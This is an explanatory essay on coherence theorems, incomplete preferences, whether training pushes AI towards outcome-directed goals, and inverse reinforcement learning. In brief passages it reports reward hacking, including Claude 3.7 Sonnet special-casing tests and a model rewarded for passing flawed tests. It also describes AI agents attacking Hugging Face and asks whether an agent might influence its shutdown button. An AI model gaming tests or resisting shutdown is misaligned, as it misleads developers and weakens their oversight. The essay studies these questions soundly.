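Sami Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested that agents with gaps should trade only when they strictly prefer what is on offer. This rule protects the agent from ending up with A−, but it can make the agent pass up a sure gain. If the agent can swap A for B, and then B for A plus a dollar, it will refuse the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, and so miss a free dollar.

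Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead. It picks any plan that is acceptable by its current preferences and that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. Keeping A is a worse plan than swapping twice to gain a dollar, so the agent swaps. Petersen proves that such an agent is invulnerable when it knows what will happen. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent plans by predicting its own later choices. If it instead makes a new plan at every step, the proof also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

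In the situations that Petersen's theorems cover, an agent without a utility function can avoid every dominated strategy. This leaves open how different such an agent is from one with a utility function. Robert Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that when we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the agent's preferences. The set works like a committee that prefers one option to another only when all its members agree.

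Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members of such a committee would do better to make deals. Suppose there are two members, and they will receive one of two equally likely offers. One offer raises the first member's utility by 3 and lowers the second member's by 1, and the other does the reverse. If the committee considers the offer only when it arrives, one member will always object. But if they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each member gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. An agent with corresponding gaps in its preferences has the same reason to commit in advance, and it then acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two utilities.

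Petersen's rule excludes the plan of refusing both offers, because accepting both is better for both members. It allows the agent to accept both offers, only the first, or only the second. The last two plans are permissible because each is better for one member than accepting both. But each of the three permissible plans maximises some weighted sum of the two members' utilities. For example, accepting only the first offer does so if the first member's utility gets more than three quarters of the weight. An observer could therefore describe the agent as maximising expected utility whichever permissible plan it picked.

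Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down, but the design would fail if the systems closed their gaps over time. Petersen argues that they would not. A mule that can't compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred the hay all along. Petersen proves that agents that meet options they had not known about always keep some gaps, however many choices they face. One commenter on Petersen's post objected that the proposal merely makes the gaps close at the start, when the agent picks its plan, instead of over time.

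The commenter is right that a single run may look just like the behaviour of an agent with complete preferences, but Petersen is also right that the agent could have picked another plan and that a small bonus needn't have changed its choice. Whether a gap in the agent's preferences about being shut down would remain depends on which plans are available, and especially on whether a deal like the committee's would make it worthwhile for the agent to influence the shutdown button.

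Philosophers also disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left-hand box offers the same chances of the egg or the album as the other, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that rationality requires preferring the better chances in such cases. If that is right, even an agent that can't compare the egg with the album must prefer the extra dollar in some gambles.

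### Would an advanced AI system bother to be coherent?

Even if money pumps succeeded against every violation of the axioms, it would not follow that advanced AI systems would avoid those violations. In 2023, the philosopher Adam Bales, one of the three who defended incomplete preferences in 2013, examined whether they would. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model AI systems, but notes that nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity.

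The nearest thing to a money pump in this case involves an agent that will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to escape the risk, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. The penny does buy a reduction in risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, though paying may seem foolish. A machine might behave this way by design, for instance if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people.

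Being open to money pumps may also cost an agent very little in practice. The boards of many successful companies decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice ranks plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In principle someone could pump money out of this board, but they would have to know its preferences and be able to make the right offers in the right order. Most people who want to take advantage of a company have easier methods, such as lying to it or using better knowledge of the market. These methods work just as well against an agent that satisfies all four axioms.

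Full coherence also has drawbacks. Nobody can calculate exact expected utilities over a detailed description of the world in a reasonable time, and effort put into consistency could go into learning something useful instead. Bales adds a less obvious drawback, which arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences has to give up at least one of these, and may end up preferring A to C. It would then use resources to get A instead of C, making things worse by the original system's preferences.

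Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation might push advanced systems towards acting like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. This is much weaker than the original conclusion, but probably all that money pumps can support. Whether training puts such pressure on AI systems is a separate question.

Coherence arguments support firmer conclusions when we know in advance what an agent wants and what it has to spend. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator named Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a budget of $100 million. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million, and a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. So if he saves as many lives as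 possible, there must be a price per life below which he accepts every option and above which he rejects every option, apart from options too large for his remaining budget.

This is a substantive prediction that Robert's choices could falsify. It follows because we decided that lives and dollars are what count before looking at his choices. In a discussion of his own post, Shah agreed that coherence results are informative about particular systems whose resources we can identify. He objected only to drawing conclusions about AI solely from the assumption that it is intelligent. Applying Robert's case to an AI system therefore requires independent evidence of what the system is trying to achieve.

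### Whether the numbers describe anything inside the agent

Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. Any price between those two figures fits his decisions. Yudkowsky suggests that Robert might find it taboo to put a price on a life, and might just rearrange his spending until he can't find a way to save anyone else. On the as-if reading, a price can correctly describe his choices even if he has never thought about one.

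Realists, who think the numbers stand for something real in the agent, face a difficulty even with agents who satisfy every axiom. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we also change the rule for combining them with utilities. For instance, we can replace each probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, which makes certainty 10 and impossibility 1. The two sides of a fair coin then get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, even though one side is certain to come up and certainty is 10. The preferences stay the same if we score a gamble by subtracting 1 from each degree of belief, multiplying by the utility of the outcome, and adding the results.

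For the agent with the fruit, the 60% chance of an apple becomes a degree of belief of 6.4, and the 40% chance of a banana becomes 4.6. The gamble scores (6.4 − 1) × 1 + (4.6 − 1) × 0 = 5.4. The certain cherry has a degree of belief of 10 and scores (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 5.4, so the agent is still indifferent. Every score is nine times the ordinary expected utility, so this agent always makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser, and no experiment on its choices could show which description is true.

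Zynda concludes that an agent whom we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that rational beliefs follow the laws of probability must give up realism about degrees of belief, treat beliefs as merely more or less confident, without numbers, or offer some other reason, such as simplicity, for taking the usual representation as the true one.

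One might reply that b is just p on a different scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations have the same meaning. The reply is plausible for 9p + 1, since anyone can convert one into the other. But realists then have to say which features of a representation belong to the agent and which belong only to the notation, and the theorem doesn't determine this.

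Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject using these theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities, or to justify the rules that people should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. They argue that such definitions are either inaccurate or uninteresting, and that similar problems undermine the justification. The Allais experiment illustrates the inaccuracy. Most of its subjects violate independence, so no utility function of the required type exists for them, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't want anything.

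The theorems have a more modest use in measurement. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) complains that decision theorists have confused measuring beliefs and desires with justifying claims about what rational ones are like. The cherry's 0.6 is a measurement, and it is accurate if the agent satisfies the axioms, just as a spring balance is accurate if its spring stretches in proportion to the load. But weighing something on the balance doesn't prove that springs stretch this way.

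If an AI system's choices satisfied the axioms over a fixed list of outcomes, its measured utilities would predict its choice between any two lotteries over that list, whether the system contained p, 9p + 1 or neither. They wouldn't predict its choices about a fruit that wasn't on the list.

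## Whether training pushes AI towards coherent goals about outcomes

Training, unlike a theorem about preferences, can change what a machine does. If training gives low scores to behaviour that wastes time or money, it may remove the kind of inconsistency that a money pump exploits, even if nobody offers the system a trade. Appealing to training is the best way to repair the coherence argument, because it replaces a claim about logic with a claim about what training tends to produce. But the repaired argument also requires training to produce systems with goals about outcomes, which is harder to establish.

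### Paying more for less at the gym

Grace accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks this shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, which is less than Shah's readers suppose. Coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace also distinguishes an agent whose behaviour an observer can explain as coherent from one that is coherent given the preferences it really has. Suppose an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could explain this as coherent by supposing that the bot wanted exactly this series of purchases, or just likes agreeing to things. But if the bot chooses because it prefers having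 a membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison, then it wastes $52 a year by its own standards.

This waste creates pressure to change. The bot might notice the problem and revise its preferences, its makers might correct it, or a more consistent bot might replace it. Grace concentrates on the first possibility and expects the other two to work similarly. For systems produced by gradient descent, correction by the makers matters most, since it doesn't require the system to notice the problem.

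Grace then argues that agents under this pressure usually become more goal-directed. For example, an agent with no settled price for red balls might treat anything from ten to fifteen blue balls as fair. It may then sell a red ball for ten and buy it back for fifteen, losing five blue balls. The obvious fix is to settle on one price, such as twelve. The agent is much less likely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to trading. Once it stops undoing its own work, it also gets more of what it wanted, as a company does when it stops hiring chief executives who reverse each other's policies.

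Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fail Allais's test. The force may not apply at all to a creature that has habits but nothing like preferences.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right. Replying to Grace, Ngo objected that the argument now depends on internal preferences that Grace never properly describes. A footnote suggests that something might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared designing AI based on utilities to designing an artificial liver based on health points, the single number that video games use for a character's condition. Such a number might help a doctor decide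 whom to treat first, but it contains no information about livers.

Grace's best answer compares two parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. The couple in the second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and they will probably drive off once they agree. This shows that a conflict can be real before it affects behaviour. In a neural network, though, someone would first have to find the parts that disagree, and Ngo is right that nobody has said in general what to look for. Ngo has since lost confidence in the 2019 post's two definitions of coherence, but still stands by its general argument.

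Part of the dispute with Shah was about the word "imply". Shah originally used it in a title denying that coherence arguments imply goal-directed behaviour, which in ordinary English can mean that they don't make such behaviour more likely. The title now uses "entail" instead.

### A theorem about where a robot ends up

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, proves a result about an agent's behaviour without appealing to inner preferences. In its setting, each action has one certain result, the agent's policy may depend on the time and the current state, and only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is trivially optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case.

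Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. For staying in the kitchen to be optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the office, and for staying in the office to be optimal, the office must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to the storeroom. If the robot's behavior is optimal, all three rooms must therefore have the same value, so no preference about where to end up can explain what it does.

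The general proof works backwards from the end. With one step to go, a state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it. With two steps to go, it is worth as much as the best state the agent can reach next, and so on. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state of the highest available value. Suppose that at some time the policy picks X over Y from one state and Y over X from another. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must be equally valuable, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must be equally valuable too. Each such inconsistency therefore forces two final states to have the same value. If these equalities link all the final states, only the trivial values are left. If they don't, the final states fall into groups that we can rank without contradiction, and the policy is optimal for that ranking.

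With one move left, the robot has 27 possible policies, since it has three choices in each of three rooms. The theorem excludes six of them, those in which no two starting rooms lead to the same room. It allows the policy of moving from the kitchen to the office and otherwise staying put, because that policy is optimal if the office and the storeroom are equally good and the kitchen is worse.

Giving the robot a hundred moves doesn't exclude a larger share of policies, because it can wander for 99 steps and still go to the office on the last one. Under the theorem, wandering is a mistake only if it makes the final state worse. It might do that in a long corridor, where a robot that wanders too long can't reach the door in time. Wandering would also make the final state worse if that state included the battery's remaining charge and the charge had value.

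The theorem's content comes from assuming that only the final state has value. If the robot also earns a point for every step on which it stays still, staying still is optimal, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the theorem depends on this assumption. In their view, coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over something specific and distant, such as the state of the world much later, rather than over anything at all. They compare this to electric fields. One can produce any field by placing charges in the right positions, but in empty space, away from the charges, fields obey strict rules.

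Even this assumption can become empty. If the final state includes a log of every move, any policy is optimal for an agent that values the log that policy produces. As with Dreier's diner, the theorem rules out no policy until we decide which features of the final state count. One commenter similarly objected that if we can describe the world however we like, everything optimises something far away. The commenter also thought the theorem assumed most of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove, and asked why a superintelligence would be one of the systems with goals of this kind.

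One of the post's authors answered that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it were maximising utility over distant things. This is plausible while the system carries out a particular plan, but it doesn't follow that the system has the same aim in its next task, or that it wants as much of anything as possible. The commenter accepted that long-term planners are the more worrying systems, but still thought that planning with preferences about a resource was very different from being a "hardcore optimizer" of it.

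The result extends to nearly optimal agents, since the tied states then have nearly equal values. But the proof fails if the agent can't see what state it is in, which is normal for any system acting in the real world.

### Would training remove strange preferences?

Years after Shah's post appeared, Yudkowsky commented that it missed how the argument works. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will give a low score to strategies that go round in circles, like the pizza diner's, and that natural selection works against such strategies in animals. He also said that reinforcement learning "would crush out infinite preferences over histories like that", in answer to the possible objection that an agent could value the circular history infinitely for its own sake.

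Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, which the argument has to justify. The second is that a very competent agent of this kind will do dangerous things, such as acquiring resources. Shah's point was only that the second part is useless without the first. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had now given a legitimate reason for the first, because companies do train AI systems on results, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. The commenter also expected, as a strong default, that future powerful systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and no coherence theorem establishes it.

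To show that the first part can fail, the commenter imagined a class of unruly pupils trading on a play stock market. They want the price display to show funny numbers, such as 69 or 666, and don't care how much play money they end up with. Anyone who did care about the money would find easy profits everywhere. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, so coherent traders would dominate the market.

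Training weakens whatever lowers the score, much as markets give less influence to people who lose money, whatever those people want. A pupil with $1,000 who keeps selling shares worth $100 for $69 loses $31 on each sale and has $8 left after 32 sales. But a pupil who waits until the price is already close to $69 before nudging it loses almost nothing, and stays in the market with the same odd preference.

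What training removes depends on what the score measures. Suppose the coffee robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per step. If it likes to turn in a four-step circle before setting off, it scores four points less than it could, and training will tend to eliminate the circle. Without the step penalty, circling doesn't lower the score, so training doesn't discourage it. Developers can also score how the robot does its job, which rewards preferences about conduct. Yudkowsky is right about a preference so strong that the agent would give up any amount of reward for it, as long as training tests it. A weak preference about the route, or one that doesn't lower the score during training, could survive.

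Yudkowsky also cited an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a practical result of this kind of training. Arepo's *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) criticises explanations of the attack that rely on the idea that acquiring power is useful for almost any goal. A successful attack is good evidence that agents can steer towards a result through many steps, but weaker evidence about what they would steer towards in another setting.

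Shah has moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view. When writing the original post, Shah did not expect reinforcement learning on large networks to lead to human-level AI. Shah later thought this more likely, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, but still thought it unclear whether such training leads to goal-directed systems.

### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

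Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that developers can train a system on outcomes without making it value them. In the usual algorithms, reward makes the computations that led to it more influential in similar situations.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description of such a computation based on Turner's example of a rubbish-collecting robot. Whenever the robot's rubbish detector responds to something near the centre of its view, the robot runs a particular grabbing routine. Reward can make this rule more influential even though the rule doesn't refer to reward, or even to a clean floor.

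Suppose this robot earns 1 point for picking up rubbish and would earn 100 points for pressing a button, but at the start of training it presses the button only once in a million tries. On average, a standard policy-gradient update changes the robot's tendency to take an action in proportion to the action's probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. For the button, this is 0.000001 × 99, or about 0.0001. The robot will probably never press the button, since the chance of even one press in 10,000 tries is about 1%. If it never does, the 100 points have no effect on its weights, and training doesn't reach the policy that earns the most reward, even though that policy exists.

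A robot could instead learn a model of the world, use it to predict reward, and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward. Such a robot could work out what the button does and go straight to it. One critic therefore wanted Turner to claim only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The same critic thought the brain's reward system has an outsized influence on what people end up pursuing, though it isn't the only influence. Others said the point was already familiar from earlier work on how a trained system's objective can differ from the one used to train it. The reply was that this work is mostly about what training selects for and doesn't examine how reward changes a network.

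Selection can nevertheless favour caring about the score. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a model as having several motivations that it might act on, each leading to behaviour with some expected reward. Behaviour that earns a high reward strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of the others. For example, a model writing a program might be motivated to make it work, to make the tests pass, or to get a high score. If the tests are sound, all three motivations may lead to the same program and reward. But if one test requires a wrong answer, the first motivation leads to a correct program that fails the test, while the other two lead to a program that passes. Training then weakens the first motivation, which is the one the developers wanted.

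Something like this seems to have happened to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code that handled the given tests as special cases instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, in which the model earned reward without doing the task as intended. But when a customer sees the same behaviour in ordinary use, the model is receiving no reward. It may want the tests to pass, want a high score even though nobody is scoring it, or simply have learned a habit.

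Even if training produces goals, it needn't combine them into one. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* discusses the view that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, which rewarding events strengthen or weaken. Someone who likes both dogs and diamonds has good reason not to throw away money that could buy more of either. Avoiding that waste requires some coordination between the two values, but not a single utility function that applies in every context. On this view, Grace's force could be real without producing anything close to an agent that maximises one thing.

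### Do more capable models fail more consistently?

If training pushed models towards stable goals, one might expect the mistakes of more capable models to follow a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into bias, which is the error that remains in the average result, and variance, which measures how much the results differ between attempts. The error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, and they call variance's share of it "error-incoherence".

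In the coding part of the study, each result is a list of the unit tests (small automatic checks) a program passed. We can score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

For one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Across many tests, it is the chance of passing a test on another attempt after failing it once. A model that always fails in the same way gets 0%, whether it has a wrong goal or no idea what to do.

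The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. They did the coding tasks as agents with tools, and also answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge and a set of questions about AI safety. In every case, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task, separating those with more reasoning or actions than the median from those with less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups scored about equally well. This is the study's most convincing result, and it is evidence against the idea that long failures mostly come from steadily pursuing a wrong answer.

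The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so their average endpoint got close to the minimum while individual endpoints were still scattered around it. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily.

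RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In the bowl experiment, the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had another goal, so their bias doesn't measure misalignment. RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9% of its error is incoherent, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal very competently. The table shows the same problem, because the model that passes 27 times out of 30 gets the highest incoherence figure.

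Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, answered that RobertM's imaginary model would put us in a much better position, and that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. His answer has some merit, because combining attempts can reduce variance. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group. But as they note, an agent usually can't undo an action in the world and average it with other attempts.

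The study also offers a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Among all systems that change over time, those that optimise one fixed objective have measure zero, which means roughly that a randomly picked system would almost certainly not be one of them. RobertM quotes a reply from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that the systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero. Training still produces language models, because it doesn't pick systems at random. This reply refutes the argument that the rarity of a kind of system is evidence about what training will find, but it doesn't affect the study's measurements.

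Other critics questioned what the measurements mean. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results would also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and they expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. The study therefore doesn't test the case in which a capable system faithfully pursues a badly chosen target.

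An entity can also become more capable and less well organised at the same time. In the study's survey, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. One commenter on RobertM's post found this believable and gave the example of Google, which is far more powerful than when it had fewer than ten employees, but whose parts probably work together less well than they could. The commenter added that this is little comfort to anyone in Google's way, just as a human with muddled aims is still more dangerous to an anthill than a worm is.

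In reply to RobertM, one of the study's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The author also said the study didn't measure whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. That kind of consistency matters more for the argument about goals. Suppose a robot heads for the left-hand door in half its runs and the right-hand door in the other half, and finds a way round every obstacle each time. Its results vary widely between runs, but it pursues a goal consistently within each one.

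## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to find out which reward function an agent is maximising by observing what it does. The agent might be a robot that heads for a door and finds a way round every obstacle. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Researchers hope to use it on people, who find it hard to write down everything they want but show some of it in what they do.

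Finding a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour is easy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes the function that gives zero reward for everything, because all policies then earn the same reward.

Suppose a robot can be in a kitchen or an office, and at each step it can stay where it is or change rooms. It always goes to the office and stays there. It earns x for each step that ends in the kitchen and y for each step that ends in the office. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) restate Ng and Russell's theorem that, in effect, a policy is optimal exactly when the agent could never gain by departing from it for one step and then resuming it. Here, departing means ending one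 step in the kitchen instead of the office, so the robot's policy is optimal exactly when y is at least as large as x. This holds when x and y are 0 and 1, 3 and 500, or both 0.

We therefore can't test a proposed reward function by how well it fits behaviour, because the zero reward fits every agent perfectly. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help, because the zero reward fits its behaviour in those too. Amin and Singh instead count a method as successful if it identifies the reward of every agent that isn't indifferent to everything, ignoring differences of zero point and unit, as with utilities. They can't also require it to recognise indifferent agents, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one that wants to be in the office.

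### Reward shaping

Reward functions can also look very different and still make the same policies optimal. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one can give each state any number Φ, called its potential, and change the reward for every move as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

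Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This change is called reward shaping, and it does not affect the optimal policies.

In the two-room example, let γ be 0.5, and give the kitchen a potential of 0 and the office a potential of −4.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to office | 1 | −1 |
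| Stay in the office | 1 | 3 |
| Office to kitchen | 0 | 4 |

A robot that starts in the office does best by staying there under both rewards, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a robot that dislikes entering the office and loves leaving it. Under the original reward, staying for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, leaving and coming straight back is worth 1, and leaving for good is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, the same plans are worth 6, 5 and 4. Every plan gains exactly 4 because the potentials of all later states cancel out and only that of the starting state remains.

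This matters mainly if the two functions can make different predictions, which depends on what the observer attaches the rewards to. Suppose the observer attaches them to the robot's buttons, so that in the office the "stay" button earns 3 and the "leave" button earns 4. Then the door jams, and pressing "leave" does nothing. The shaped reward now predicts that the robot will press "leave" forever, earning 4 each time. The original reward gives nothing for that button and predicts that the robot will press "stay". If the observer had attached the rewards to the moves themselves, the two functions would still agree, because a failed attempt to leave would count as staying.

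Cao and colleagues connect this problem with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. A government that changes its policy can't assume that people will keep behaving as they did, so it needs to know what they are trying to achieve, and a reward function that merely reproduces their past behaviour isn't enough.

Cao and colleagues study agents that choose partly at random but choose better actions more often. The probabilities show how much better those actions are, but they don't determine the reward function. In the two-room example there are four rewards, one for each button in each room. The policy gives only two independent numbers, the probability of staying in each room, so two numbers remain free. In general, one number remains free for every state. Whatever values we assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. *Fast Rates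 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general sets of states and actions. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent has no chance of reaching.

### What more environments can show

Jamming the door helps identify the robot's reward, because a robot that keeps pressing "leave" can't have the original one. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. If γ falls to 0.1, staying in the office under the shaped reward is worth 3 + 0.3 + 0.03 + …, or about 3.33, so the robot should leave for 4, whereas under the original reward it should still stay. In practice, it is easier to change an agent's surroundings than to find another agent that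 wants the same things but is less patient.

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. Suppose the building also has a storeroom. Watching the robot stay in the office shows that the office's reward is at least as high as any other room's, but not how the other rooms rank. Set the reward at 1 for the office and 0 for the kitchen, and let the storeroom's unknown reward be in between. The observer can offer the robot two one-way doors, one to the storeroom and one that leads to the office or the kitchen with equal probability. If the robot takes the gamble, the storeroom's reward is no more than 0.5, and the next trial can offer a 25% chance of the office. Ten such trials narrow the storeroom's reward to a range of about 0.001.

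This method gave the cherry its utility of 0.6. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can set up any environment on a fixed set of states and actions, the number of environments needed to infer the reward function grows only logarithmically. When only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

These results show that an observer can infer goals from behaviour under an explicit added premise, which people don't satisfy. The agent must have the same reward function in all the environments, and must either choose optimally or deviate from the optimum in a way the observer already knows.

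### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, laziness and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

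They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π for every reward function is enough.

Suppose Maya sets her alarm for six every evening, and every morning she switches it off and sleeps until eight. Most of her friends would say that she wants to get up early but gives in to the comfort of her bed. Her behaviour is also compatible with these pairs:

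- A rational planner with reward R: she likes setting alarms and sleeping late, and she gets what she likes.
- An anti-rational planner with reward −R: she hates all this, and always chooses whatever is worst for her.
- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero: she wants nothing, and follows a routine that doesn't depend on what she wants.

The rational planner can simply take the action with the highest immediate reward, if R gives 1 to whatever Maya does and 0 to everything else, as Shah's U(h, a) does. The anti-rational planner −p is defined to do with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward, so given −R it does what p does with R.

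More observation can't distinguish these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what Maya would do in situations she has never faced. Since every pair produces that policy, anyone who only wants to predict Maya can use whichever is most convenient. But the choice matters for a machine that is supposed to help her. With R it would let her sleep, with −R it would force her out of bed, and with a reward of zero it would have no reason to do anything.

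Suppose the machine can choose among policies that earn between 0 and 10 under R, and it picks one that earns 7. If R is right, it falls short of the best policy by 3. If −R is right, the best policy is the one that earns 0 under R, and the machine falls short by 7. The two shortfalls always add up to 10, so whichever policy the machine picks, one of them is at least 5, half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the same bound from a more general theorem.

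### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, and we might hope that this preference would rule out the absurd accounts of Maya. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Maya's behaviour has a million bits. We can turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for her behaviour by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, every compatible pair has at least 999,900 bits. We can also turn the program for her behaviour into the indifferent planner with a zero reward, by adding an instruction to ignore the reward and run that program. If this takes another 100 bits, the pair has at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is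 within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the crude rational planner and its anti-rational twin.

The account that Maya's friends give is probably longer, because it has to specify both what she does in every situation and how far that falls short of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this takes with anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, and judgements about that vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person when the questions come in a different order. Such an account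 contains information that the behaviour alone does not.

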